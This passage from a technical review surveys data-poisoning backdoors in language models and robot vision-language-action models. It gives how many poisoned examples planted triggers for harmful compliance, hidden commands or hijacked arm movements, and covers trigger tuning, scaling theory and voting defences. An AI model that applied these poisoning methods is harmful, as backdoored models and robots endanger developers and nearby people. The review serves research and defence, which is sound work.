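k(1 − w_task − w_trigger)² + (a + qm)·w_task² + c·w_trigger²,

where q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, for clean data that match it exactly. The solution for the trigger weight is

w_trigger = 1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + qm)).

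Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples, the trigger weight is 3% with no clean data, 63% with 5,000 matching clean examples and 76% with 100,000. Adding only poisoned examples never raises the weight above a/(a + c), or about 3%. Adding matching clean examples raises it towards 1/(1 + c/k), where k is the number of poisoned examples. The formula therefore predicts that once a dataset contains plenty of matching clean examples, the strength of the backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples, and further clean data make almost no difference.

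The same reasoning fits the agents of Pallakonda and colleagues. They tested their models on requests of the same kind as the training data, so a model that tied the malicious command to the task would issue it with or without the trigger, as happened when clean examples were scarce. Clarke and colleagues tested on unrelated questions, where a model that made the same mistake would appear to have learned nothing.

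The formula also fails in other cases. With 100,000 clean examples, it predicts a gradual decline as the poison count falls. At 400 poisoned examples it gives a weight of 21%, but the experiment found no effect. It also doesn't allow for extra clean data weakening a backdoor, which happened at 500 poisoned examples. Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, learned the German backdoor from poisoned examples alone once it had about 50,000 of them. For these reasons, the researchers offer the formula as a simplified hypothesis. They did not test pretraining or large models.

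Anyone who tests a contributor's data by training a model on that data alone could miss this kind of backdoor, which would appear only after the developer mixed the data with similar clean data from elsewhere.

### Later clean training and image triggers

Later training may remove even a backdoor that fine-tuning has firmly installed. Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, then gave them preference training. When the preference training was clean, the attack success rate ended near zero in all four. In the smallest model, poisoning up to 4% of the harmful requests, or 180 examples, left no measurable backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw a similar effect in versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo fine-tuned on 90 and 180 poisoned examples. They gave these models the same simulated post-training as Pythia, and about 100 examples of it cut the attack success rate to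 below 30%.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that preference training deactivates the backdoor without erasing it, because the earlier poison made a later attack easier. In the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the preference data gave a 93% success rate, while poisoning 1% of the preference data and 0.5% of the harmful fine-tuning requests gave 100%. They describe these budgets as equal, but the percentages refer to different datasets, and 0.5% of the 4,500 requests is only about 22 examples. The evidence was clearer with an alternative to this kind of preference training, in which a separate reward model scores the answers. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the reward model's data had almost no effect, but poisoning both revived the backdoor.

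The constant count may also be harder to reach when the trigger is visual. On *BackdoorVLM*, a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, image triggers failed at a poisoning rate of 1% and worked at about 5%. These two rates don't establish whether a larger dataset would need more poisoned images, but they give reason for caution about applying a count measured on text triggers to a model that acts on camera images.

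### Thresholds for each behaviour

The counts below range from about 30 to several thousand poisoned examples. The experiments differ in model, learning rate and standard of success as well as in behaviour, so the counts show roughly how many examples an attacker might need but don't rank the behaviours by difficulty.

| Experiment | Behaviour | Dataset | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
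|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Complies with harmful requests | 1,000 to 100,000 in total | about 30 to 34 (from fitted formula) | 80% |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Answers in German | 1,000 to 100,000 in total | 50 to 90 | over 80% |
| Sanderson and colleagues, before preference training | Complies with harmful requests | 24,500 in total | 90 | over 90% |
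| Pallakonda and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Issues a hidden command | 795 to 3,181 clean | at least 750, often 1,000 or more | 90% or higher, depending on seed |
| Clarke and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Answers in German, learned from number lists | 100,000 clean | 500 | 18% |
| Clarke and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Answers in German, learned from number lists | 100,000 clean | 1,500 | 70% |
| Clarke and colleagues, Gemma-3-4b-it | Answers in German, learned from number lists | 30,000 in total | 3,000 | 43% (best point in training) |

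## Why a fixed number could suffice, and when it should not

The fine-tuning attacks with text triggers needed nearly the same number of poisoned examples whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the Nightshade experiments, the number needed rose in proportion to the number of clean images of the attacked concept. Both results make sense because a clean example counteracts the poison only if it pushes the model towards a different answer in the situation the attacker targets.

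### A trigger that clean data never contain

Suppose a model scores an input by adding up weighted features, and one feature, t, is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. After each example, training adjusts every weight in proportion to the model's error multiplied by the value of that weight's feature. Because t is 0 on clean examples, only poisoned examples change the trigger's weight. If each exposure to a poisoned example raises that weight by roughly the same amount, its final value depends on the number of exposures, and a hundredfold increase in clean data does not change it.

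The size of each adjustment also depends on the learning rate, which would explain why Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned examples at lower rates. By this argument, cutting the rate sixteenfold should have required sixteen times as many examples, but in their runs it took only four and a half times as many.

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) proved a version of the argument for classifiers. They considered clean data that use only some of the features available to the model, and a trigger that switches on an unused one. If the model fits all its training data without error, a fixed number of poisoned examples will very probably plant the backdoor however much clean data there is, so the poisoning rate can fall towards zero as the clean data grow.

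However, the number of poisoned examples that suffices in their theorem grows with the flexibility of the type of model, as measured by its VC dimension. For a linear classifier, the VC dimension is about the number of inputs, or some 3,000 for a small colour image. For a large neural network, it would be so big that the theorem can't explain why 250 documents were enough. The theorem supports the claim that the amount of clean data doesn't matter, but not the claim that only a few poisoned examples are needed.

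Manoj and Blum also describe conditions that protect the model. A backdoor needs spare capacity, meaning room for the model to give arbitrary answers on unusual inputs without changing its answers on normal ones, so a problem with no spare capacity has no backdoors. Limiting the size of a linear classifier's weights can also expose an attack. If the trigger is small compared with the gap between the clean classes, no classifier within the limit can fit a sufficiently poisoned dataset without error, and the developer can detect the poisoning from the remaining training error.

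The argument leaves out two features of real training. Features in a neural network share weights, so clean examples can disturb a backdoor indirectly, as in the slow fading of the German backdoor in Pythia. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, including the steps on clean data. If training continued until this shrinkage balanced the effect of the poisoned examples, a simple squared-error model would give the trigger a weight of k/(k + λN), where λ is the strength of the decay. The attacker would then need to poison a constant fraction of the data. In the regression model of Clarke and colleagues, a constant, c, replaces λN once similar clean data are plentiful. The nearly constant counts in the language-model experiments suggest that those runs were closer to the constant-c case.

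### A scene that clean data do contain

Now suppose the attacker wants to change behaviour in a scene that occurs naturally. A certain kind of level crossing appears in m clean clips, in which the driver stops, and in k poisoned clips, in which the car drives on. If nothing else distinguishes the two sets, the model can't fit both. The best compromise under the usual training losses gives the attacker's action a weight of

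k/(k + m).

This is the probability of driving on if the model predicts the probability of each action, or the attacker's share of the average if it predicts a number, such as how hard to brake.

If a fraction f of the clean data shows the scene, then m = fN, so m grows with the dataset. Suppose the scene occurs in one clip in 100,000 and an attacker adds 10 poisoned clips. Among 10 million clips, 100 clean ones show the scene, so the attacker's weight is 10/110, or about 9%. Among a billion clips, 10,000 clean ones show it, and the weight falls to about 0.1%. To get back to 9%, the attacker would need 1,000 poisoned clips, which is the same poisoning rate as before. This model is illustrative, and the numbers are not measurements.

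The effect of a 9% weight depends on how the model turns weights into actions. A classifier that picks the most likely answer would still always stop. To change its answer, the poisoned clips would have to outnumber the clean ones, which would take more than 100 in the smaller dataset and more than 10,000 in the larger one. Fewer would be enough if the clean clips showed different actions. If 60 of the 100 showed a full stop and 40 showed the car slowing to a crawl, 61 poisoned clips would make "drive on" the most common answer.

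A policy that averages actions would be affected at any dose, but only slightly at a low one. If the clean drivers brake at 4 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second, they stop in 50 metres. A 9% weight on not braking would add about 5 metres to that distance, and a 0.1% weight would add about 5 centimetres. The effect also depends on how extreme the poisoned action is. Clips of a car accelerating would shift the average further than the same number of clips of a car holding its speed.

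A policy that samples its actions would drive on at about one crossing in 11 with the smaller dataset and one in 1,000 with the larger. In a fleet that meets such crossings 10,000 times a day, this would happen about 900 times a day with the smaller dataset and 10 times with the larger. If the policy draws a new action many times during one approach, the attacker's action is more likely to come up. With a weight of 0.1% and 100 independent draws, it would come up at least once in about 10% of approaches, though taking that action for only a tenth of a second might do no harm.

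The formula can't be right when m is zero, because it gives the attacker full weight for a single poisoned example, but 100 poisoned documents were not enough in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. One fix is to add a constant c for the resistance that exists even without contrary examples, as in the regression model above. The weight becomes k/(k + m + c), and an attacker who wants a weight of 50% needs c + fN poisoned clips. The table uses c = 100, chosen only for illustration.

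| Clips in the dataset | Needed if clean data never contain the trigger | Needed if one clip in 100 million contains it | Needed if one clip in 100,000 contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| 10 million | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 100 million | 100 | 101 | 1,100 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 110 | 10,100 |

The number of poisoned examples needed can therefore look constant over a wide range of dataset sizes, then rise once the clean examples of the scene become numerous compared with c. Attacks on a model's general quality are at the other extreme, because nearly every clean example counteracts them. Halder and colleagues were studying this kind of damage, so they used higher poisoning rates than backdoor researchers do.

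Nightshade's linear growth fits this formula, but its low dose does not. The dose was only 2% of the clean related images, and a weight of 2% would hardly ever change a picture. Images optimised for poisoning evidently influence the model much more than ordinary ones, so a poisoned example need not have the same weight as a clean one.

The model also assumes that the poisoned and clean clips look alike. If every poisoned clip came from a camera with the same scratch on its lens, the network could fit both sets by continuing to drive only when it detected the scratch. The clean clips would then do little to counteract the poisoned ones, and the attack would amount to a backdoor with the scratch as its trigger.

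### Triggers that resemble ordinary variation

Many physical triggers fall between these two cases. Plenty of clean images contain small yellow patches, even though none contains a particular yellow sticker, so clean data vary somewhat in the direction of the trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) worked out how strong such a trigger must be as the poisoning rate falls.

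Their data consist of two classes, each a cloud of points with normally distributed noise. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points in a fixed direction, and gives them the other class's label. The size of the shift, α, is measured relative to the natural spread of the clean data in that direction. At test time the attacker applies the same shift.

The model is a single neuron, which Seddik and Seddik study in two versions. Without feature learning, it can only reweight the inputs it already has. The trigger's weight grows in proportion to πα, and a triggered test input multiplies that weight by another α, so the total effect depends on πα². With feature learning, the neuron also responds to the square of the input along a direction that it has adapted to the trigger. The weight on this squared response grows as πα², a triggered input multiplies it by α², and the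 effect depends on πα⁴. The trigger strength needed for a given attack success rate is therefore proportional to

- π^(−1/2) without feature learning, so a hundredfold cut in the rate requires a trigger ten times stronger
- π^(−1/4) with feature learning, so the same cut requires a trigger about 3.2 times stronger.

The poison changes accuracy on clean inputs only by an amount of order π², which a developer would be unlikely to notice. At low poisoning rates, both versions have the same maximum success rate, which is below 100%. This maximum is about 98.5% for classes that a clean model separates with 93% accuracy.

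Seddik and Seddik tested the exponents in simulations of 10,000 points each. Some simulations used artificial classes, and others imitated pairs of image classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 by matching their averages and spread. The measured slopes were close to −1/2 and −1/4. On the simulated MNIST classes, with 1% of one class poisoned and the same trigger in both cases, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it.

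They offer this as a mechanism for the near-constant counts in language models, but the theory doesn't go that far. It assumes unlimited training data and contains the poisoning rate but not N. The implied count follows from substituting π = 2k/N, since half the data belong to the attacked class. The attack's progress from no effect to its ceiling then becomes

k/(k + N/α²) without feature learning, and k/(k + 2N/α⁴) with it.

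These have the same form as k/(k + m). The ordinary variation of N clean examples counteracts the poison as much as N/α² or 2N/α⁴ contradictory examples would. For a trigger ten times as large as the natural spread, that is 10,000 or 200 examples in a dataset of a million, and a million or 20,000 in a dataset of a hundred million. Feature learning greatly lowers the poisoning rate needed, but if the trigger stays the same, the required count still grows in proportion to the dataset. To keep the count constant, the attacker would have to strengthen the trigger in proportion to the fourth root of N, or use one that clean data don't resemble at all, like the made-up strings in the language-model experiments.

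An attacker can't always strengthen the trigger. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, note that an attacker may choose any trigger strength in the training data, while at test time there are limits such as the size of a sticker on a stop sign. They therefore held the test trigger fixed and varied only the training trigger. For linear classifiers with a squared loss, the classifier's sensitivity to the trigger follows

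Aα/(B + Cα²),

where A, B and C depend on the data and the poisoning rate. It rises at first, peaks and then falls. A very strong training trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model needs only a small weight on the trigger to fit them, and the fixed test trigger is then too weak to exploit it.

Flynn and colleagues saw the same peak on two classes of CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%, averaged over 25 runs, with logistic regression and with ResNet-18, a standard image network. Their result is compatible with the theory of Seddik and Seddik, in which the test trigger grows with the training trigger. Multiplying the curve above by another α gives a curve that rises and levels off, as in their linear version.

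In the formula of Flynn and colleagues, A and C are both roughly proportional to the poisoning rate, so the peak sensitivity falls as the square root of the rate. Cutting the rate a hundredfold makes even the best-chosen training trigger about ten times less effective against a fixed sticker. This result applies to linear classifiers. The ResNet-18 curves cover only the 5% rate, so they don't show whether a network that learns features would lose as much.

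Both theories imply that the best triggers lie in directions where clean data vary least, which agrees with the argument about unopposed weights. Flynn and colleagues state this and confirm it on CIFAR-10. Seddik and Seddik write that directions of large variation are easier for the attacker, but their own formula implies the opposite because it divides by that variation.

### A limit on any defence

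The arguments so far concern ordinary training, in which one model learns from all the data. In the Lethal Dose Conjecture, Wang and colleagues propose that even the best possible defence can tolerate at most about N/n poisoned examples, where n is the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. A learner that can only memorise must see a scene to know what to do in it, so for a scene of frequency f, n is about 1/f. The limit N/n is then about fN, or m, which is also the point at which the attacker's clips begin to outnumber the clean ones in the illustrative model.

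Wang and colleagues also give a more general reason for the limit. Traffic in two countries might differ only at level crossings, where drivers stop in one country and carry on in the other. If the difference appears in a fraction f of driving clips, a learner needs about 1/f clips to tell which country it is in. An attacker who replaces those clips, fN in a dataset of N, can make one country's data look exactly like the other's. No training method can then tell from the data alone which country the clips came from.

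The conjecture is about errors on one chosen input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that it overestimates the effect of attacks meant to make a model worse in general, because the poisoned examples that would cause an error on one test input may differ from those that would cause an error on another.

### Separate models that vote

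The conjecture matters to developers because a practical method, described in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), can come close to the limit. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the content of each example, and trains one model on each part. The models then vote on every input. A poisoned example falls into only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

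Suppose 100 models each train on a separate set of 100,000 clips, and 80 of them vote to stop at a crossing while 20 vote to drive on. The attacker has to change about 30 votes, which takes at least that many poisoned clips, whatever they contain. If the developer collects a hundred times as much data and keeps 100,000 clips per model, there are 10,000 models, and with the same 80–20 split the attacker needs at least 3,000 poisoned clips. The number of poisoned clips the vote is guaranteed to withstand grows in proportion to the dataset size N. The guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would have no effect on models trained without poison.

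The number of poisoned examples needed therefore stays constant in ordinary training but need not do so in other kinds of training, as the theoretical result of Gao and others already implied.

The vote tolerates fewer poisoned examples when the task is harder. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets are about the same size. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the guarantees by using each example in several models in a controlled way. Wang and colleagues doubled the tolerated number on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on German traffic signs without losing accuracy. They did this only by altering the training images in more varied ways, so that each model needed less data.

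The method lowers accuracy. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested it on 1.28 million ImageNet images, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A single model identified the right class out of 1,000 for 52.5% of test images. Accuracy was 35.9% with three models voting and 18.3% with sixteen, and a vote among sixteen can guarantee an answer against at most eight poisoned images. The loss was smaller when the right class only had to be among 100 guesses, with the score falling from 97.0% to 83.2%. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the largest workable number of models by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs for acceptable accuracy.

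In practice, the voting models also resisted many more poisoned images than the guarantee covers, at least when the trigger was small. With a single-pixel trigger and 1,281 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 67% of the time against one model and 0.35% against sixteen voting together. With a 16-by-16-pixel patch and only 128 poisoned images, it succeeded 95% of the time against one model and 84% against sixteen.

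These tests are also direct evidence on whether the number or the rate of poisoned examples matters more. Splitting the data divides the number of poisoned examples but leaves the rate in each part unchanged. In some pairs of single-pixel attack runs with different splits, each model was therefore trained on the same number of poisoned images but at different rates.

| Voting models | Images per model | Poisoned images per model | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
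|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 427,000 | 427 | 0.1% | 15% |
| 9 | 142,000 | 427 | 0.3% | 17% |
| 1 | 1,281,000 | 1,281 | 0.1% | 67% |
| 3 | 427,000 | 1,281 | 0.3% | 75% |

Tripling the poisoning rate with the number of poisoned examples fixed raised the success rate by 2 and 8 points, and tripling the number at a fixed rate raised it by 52 and 58. Wang and Feizi call the drop in success when a dataset shrinks but the poisoning rate stays the same "poisoning overfitting". The comparison is imperfect because the voting models were narrower than the single model, and a vote can exaggerate or hide what the individual models do. The amount of clean data also made some difference. The single-pixel attack almost never worked with 384 poisoned images in the full dataset, but it succeeded 15% of the time with 427 in a third of the data.

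Voting protects common scenes much better than rare ones. Suppose a driving model needs 100 clean clips of a scene to learn it. If one clip in 1,000 shows the scene, each model needs 100,000 clips, so a dataset of a billion clips can be split among 10,000 models. If all the models agreed, they could tolerate up to about 5,000 poisoned clips. If only one clip in 100,000 shows the scene, each model needs 10 million clips. The same billion clips then support 100 models, which can tolerate at most 50 poisoned clips. A dataset of 10 million clips supports only one model, which is ordinary training with no guarantee.

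## Robot manipulation: a few poisoned demonstrations

Splitting the training data among voting models takes a lot of data, and developers who teach a robot arm a new job usually have little. The datasets in the experiments below hold between 100 and 808 demonstrations. Researchers have planted backdoors in models trained on such datasets with as few as three poisoned demonstrations, but those three were almost 1% of the data. None of the experiments shows whether three would be enough among 30,000.

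### One demonstration, many training examples

A vision-language-action model has usually learned from images and text, and often from recordings of other robots, before a developer fine-tunes it. To teach it a task, an operator steers the arm through the task many times while a computer records the camera images, the written instruction, the arm's joint positions and the operator's command at each time step. Fine-tuning gives the model the images, instruction and joint positions from one time step and adjusts it to reduce the difference between the movement it predicts and the operator's. OpenVLA, an early open model, divides each component of a movement into 256 intervals and predicts an interval much as a language model predicts a word. Its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, predicts the next eight movements at once.

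Each demonstration therefore supplies many training examples. If one lasts 100 time steps, a sequence of eight movements can start at 93 of them, so five demonstrations make 465 examples. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained some of their OpenVLA-OFT models for 50,000 updates, each on eight randomly drawn examples. If 1% of the demonstrations were poisoned and all demonstrations were equally long, such a training run would give about 4,000 exposures to poisoned examples, spread over about 3,900 updates. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough in language-model pretraining gave 250 exposures. Each document also contains many predictions, but the model makes them all in a single update.

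Five demonstrations are thus a larger dose than five documents, but the model sees less variety than it would in 465 unrelated examples. Consecutive camera images are nearly identical, and all the examples from one demonstration show the same movement in the same scene. In an extreme case, *!Imperio, smolVLA*, described below, made each poisoned demonstration by repeating a single moment for 15 seconds and pairing it with one fixed command. At 30 frames a second, three such demonstrations would contain 1,350 time steps, of which only three would be distinct.

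### Five demonstrations in 500

Huang and colleagues tried to make a robot carry out a complete task chosen by the attacker. They worked mainly in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks for a robot arm. In the suite that tests spatial relations, they replaced five of the 500 demonstrations with ones that added a cup to the scene and showed the arm putting it on a plate, while the instruction still asked for something else. An attack succeeded only if the robot grasped, lifted and released the cup, and the cup then stood still on the plate for 12 consecutive time steps. The other suites had similar targets. Each combination of model, suite and attack had 500 trials with the trigger and 500 without it.

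They compared their method with two earlier attacks that also try to redirect the robot towards a chosen goal. One is GoBA, from *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* by Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025). The other is BackdoorVLA, from *AttackVLA* by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who triggered it with an object in the scene and a word in the instruction. The table shows the attack success rate at a poisoning rate of 1%, averaged over the four suites, and how much the new method reduces performance on ordinary tasks.

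| Model | GoBA | BackdoorVLA | New method | Ordinary tasks, unpoisoned model | Ordinary tasks, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7.7% | 10.6% | 75.3% | 76.5% | 72.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 17.2% | 16.8% | 79.0% | 97.1% | 93.2% |
| π0 | 13.3% | 17.9% | 78.3% | 94.2% | 91.1% |
| π0.5 | 13.9% | 16.6% | 80.3% | 96.9% | 93.2% |

The new method averaged 78.2% across the four models. The figures for unpoisoned models come from published evaluations that may have used different procedures, so the small losses on ordinary tasks are approximate.

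The earlier attacks failed after the robot had responded to the trigger. In the spatial suite, the arm nearly always moved towards the cup under all three methods. With OpenVLA-OFT, GoBA's success rate fell by about 50 percentage points between lifting the cup and releasing it, while BackdoorVLA's fell by 45 between releasing it and leaving it stable on the plate. Five demonstrations were therefore enough to spoil the original task but not to teach a whole new one, because the robot must make many good predictions in a row as it repeatedly acts and looks again.

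Huang and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate for OpenVLA-OFT in the spatial suite. At a 1% rate, GoBA succeeded 7.6% of the time, BackdoorVLA 14.8% and the new method 86.4%. GoBA and BackdoorVLA, the two earlier attacks, succeeded more often at higher rates, but the model often became worse at ordinary tasks. The experiment used only one dataset size, so it can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned demonstrations from that of the poisoning rate.

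### What the attacker had to control

The attacker in this experiment has the model's weights and runs the fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues used the weights to tune the trigger object's appearance, size and position. They then trained the model so that the clean and poisoned demonstrations updated separate sets of added weights, which they merged at the end. Someone who uploads demonstrations to a shared dataset can't choose how the developer trains, so the rise from about 15% to 78% doesn't show what that person could do. The comparison is also uneven because, on OpenVLA-OFT, the new method started from a model that had already learned the clean tasks, while the earlier attacks started from the original pretrained model.

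Huang and colleagues tested the two parts of their method separately on OpenVLA-OFT in the spatial suite. With the special training but an untuned trigger, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. With the tuned trigger and a single set of added weights trained on the mixed data, it succeeded 69% of the time. Most of the gain therefore came from the trigger, which an outside contributor might be able to choose. But they tuned the trigger on the model they were attacking, so the 69% doesn't show how often someone who knows only the dataset would succeed.

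Their measurements also give a reason to doubt that clean data are harmless to a robot backdoor. When clean and poisoned demonstrations trained the same added weights, their updates conflicted in 68% of comparisons. *ATAAT*, by Chen, Long and colleagues, calls this problem "gradient interference" and identifies it as the main reason that ordinary backdoor training fails on these models. The conflicts suggest that clean data affect the trigger's weight in robot models, where clean and poisoned demonstrations share most of a scene and many movements. If such conflicts add up as clean data accumulate, the number of poisoned demonstrations needed would rise with the size of the dataset, but measurements at one dataset size can't show whether the conflicts add up this way.

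Further training on clean demonstrations weakened the backdoor only slowly. The attack success rate fell from 86% to 77% after 1,000 updates and to 73% after 5,000. Success on ordinary tasks also fell over the 5,000 updates, from 95% to 90%, so some of the drop in attack success probably reflects a general loss of skill.

### Trials on a real arm

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 to control a real six-jointed arm on four tasks, using 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each. The tasks included putting a toy apple in a bowl and a yellow cup in a tray. The poisoned demonstrations taught the arm to put an additional blue cup on a white plate.

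In 80 trials with the blue cup present, the arm completed the attacker's task 46 times (57.5%) and failed the instructed task 72 times (90%). The attack success rate ranged from 40% to 70% across tasks, with only 20 trials per task. Without the blue cup, the poisoned model completed the instructed task 60% of the time, and a model trained only on clean data did so 62.5% of the time.

A single model learned all four tasks, and every poisoned demonstration taught it to place the same cup on the same plate. The relevant count is therefore probably eight poisoned demonstrations among 808, though the paper describes the attack as hijacking with only two per task.

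### More poisoned demonstrations in the same dataset

Li and colleagues tested higher doses of BackdoorVLA on the LIBERO suites. In their version, the robot has to reproduce a long sequence of movements they picked at random from the benchmark. They poisoned 2%, 4% or 10% of the demonstrations, which is 10, 20 or 50 if a suite has the usual 500. The table gives the success rate averaged over the four suites.

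| Model | 2% poisoned | 4% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 61% | 75% | 76% |
| SpatialVLA | 51% | 52% | 63% |
| π0-fast | 28% | 43% | 41% |

A fivefold increase in the dose raised the average success rate by only 12 to 15 percentage points, but some individual results varied much more. For π0-fast in the spatial suite, the success rate was 44% at the lowest dose, 82% at the middle one and 41% at the highest. Differences between training runs may explain much of this variation, so the sweep is weak evidence of where a threshold lies. Li and colleagues also report two different averages for π0-fast at 4%, 43% in the sweep and 48% in their main results.

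The suite of long tasks was the clearest exception to the flat trend. OpenVLA's success rate on this suite rose from 8% to 19% and then 49%. Li and colleagues think the poisoned demonstrations covered too few of the variations in these tasks. At a 2% poisoning rate, each task has about one poisoned demonstration.

BackdoorVLA succeeded on OpenVLA 61% of the time with about ten poisoned demonstrations in Li and colleagues' experiments, and 11% of the time with five in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The difference could mean that the attack needs between five and ten demonstrations, or that putting a new object on a plate is harder to learn than repeating a sequence of movements from the benchmark.

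The attack's success also depended on the kind of trigger. At a 4% poisoning rate, it succeeded on average 67% of the time with a trigger word alone, 46% with an object alone, and 58% with both. For OpenVLA on the suite that varies the goal, the word always worked, while the object worked 5% of the time. Unlike made-up strings, household objects also appear in many clean scenes.

With longer training, the attack's success rate rose at first and later declined. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the model relying more on the clean data. They chose the training length for each model partly to keep the attack strong, which a contributor couldn't do.

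With 4% of the demonstrations poisoned, BackdoorVLA made a real Franka arm carry out the attacker's sequence in 50% of triggered trials. The model completed 60% of ordinary tasks.

### Making a robot fail

Many attacks on robot models aim only to stop the robot doing its job, but some make it do a different task. *TMT* (2026) shows simulated examples of both kinds. GoBA makes the arm carry a box marked as toxic instead of the requested groceries. *BadVLA* (2025) makes the arm move away from the objects when a white patch is in view. DropVLA lets the arm approach the right object but opens the gripper when the trigger appears.

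DropVLA needs very little poisoned data because it teaches one short action. On OpenVLA in LIBERO, poisoning 0.31% of the episodes made a visual trigger open the gripper at least 98% of the time, without the attacker controlling the training. In BadVLA, the attacker does control the training. When Huang and colleagues ran BadVLA with 1% poisoning, models failed their instructed tasks in 67% to 91% of triggered trials, depending on the model, compared with 6% to 32% for unpoisoned models in the same conditions.

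*!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) used the fewest poisoned examples in this group of experiments. The researchers trained smolVLA, a small open model, to put a Lego brick on a black square with a cheap 3D-printable arm. They fine-tuned it for 100,000 updates on 320 clean episodes, then for another 40,000 on the same episodes plus zero, one or three poisoned ones. In each poisoned episode, a word from the Harry Potter books came before the instruction and the arm moved to one fixed position. Each of the three models then made 30 attempts without the word and 90 with it at the front, middle or end of the instruction.

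| Poisoned episodes added to 320 clean ones | Success without the word | Success with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

These experiments need a control because an unfamiliar word alone nearly halved the success rate of a model that had never seen any poison (first row). A single poisoned episode lowered the rate further, but on recorded test episodes this model's predicted movements were as close to a human operator's as before. It had become less precise but hadn't learned the attacker's behaviour. With three poisoned episodes, the predictions moved far from the operator's and the arm locked into the fixed position. The threshold for this backdoor was therefore two or three episodes, at least for the one model trained at each dose.

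In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the arm's starting pose as the trigger, so the attack needs no suspicious object or word. They collected 100 real demonstrations for each of five tasks, such as opening a drawer, and poisoned ten per task. The attacker contributes only data but must be able to set the arm's pose later, as a maintenance technician could. Across five models and five tasks, the robot failed in 90% to 98% of triggered trials and remained nearly as good at ordinary tasks.

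The attack in that experiment counts as successful whenever the robot fails the task. Guo and colleagues give no failure rate for unpoisoned models that start from the altered pose, and the !Imperio control suggests that some would have failed without any poison. But their results are better evidence than Huang and colleagues' about an attacker who can't see the developer's model, because the attacker chose the pose using a substitute model, and poses chosen with one model worked about equally well against the others.

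Guo and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate on smolVLA. They chose 10% because it gave a success rate above 90%, and higher rates began to harm ordinary performance.

### The experiments side by side

The table collects the main results. For LIBERO, it assumes 500 demonstrations per suite. The last column lists what the attacker controls besides the poisoned demonstrations.

| Experiment | Demonstrations in total | Poisoned | Rate | Outcome with the trigger | Further control |
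|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, new method, simulation | 500 | 5 | 1% | Completes attacker's task in 64–87% | Model weights, training, objects in the scene |
| Huang and colleagues, GoBA and BackdoorVLA re-run | 500 | 5 | 1% | Completes attacker's task in 3–36% | Objects in the scene (and a word for BackdoorVLA) |
| Huang and colleagues, BadVLA re-run | 500 | 5 | 1% | Fails own task in 61–92% | Training, patch in view |
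| Huang and colleagues, real arm | 808 | 8 | 1% | Completes attacker's task in 57.5% | Model weights, training, objects in the scene |
| Li and colleagues, BackdoorVLA | 500 | 10 to 50 | 2–10% | Repeats attacker's movements in 28–76% (model averages) | Objects in the scene, a word in the instruction |
| Guo and colleagues, real arm | 100 | 10 | 10% | Fails own task in 90–98% | Starting pose |
| *!Imperio, smolVLA*, real arm | 323 | 3 | 0.9% | Fails own task in 100% | A word in the instruction |

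The successful attacks with the lowest doses used three poisoned demonstrations among 323, five among 500 and eight among 808. Each of those doses is about 1% of the data, so the results fit a constant rate as well as they fit the small, nearly constant count seen in language models. The behaviours, models and attackers also differ, so any trend across the rows is unreliable.

### Varying the count and the dataset size separately

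None of these experiments holds the number of poisoned demonstrations fixed while adding clean ones. !Imperio varied the poison while holding the clean data fixed, and lists the effect of a larger dataset as an open question. Researchers have answered that question for language-model fine-tuning by varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately.

The same test for robots could add 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 poisoned demonstrations to datasets of 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 clean ones. With five random seeds for each of the 25 combinations, a team would train 125 models. LIBERO has only about 2,000 demonstrations across its four suites, so the team would probably have to generate most of the clean ones in simulation. If three poisoned demonstrations are just enough among 300, the hypotheses predict these thresholds for the larger datasets.

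| Clean demonstrations | Constant count | Growth as √N | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 5 or 6 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 9 or 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 17 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 30 | 300 |

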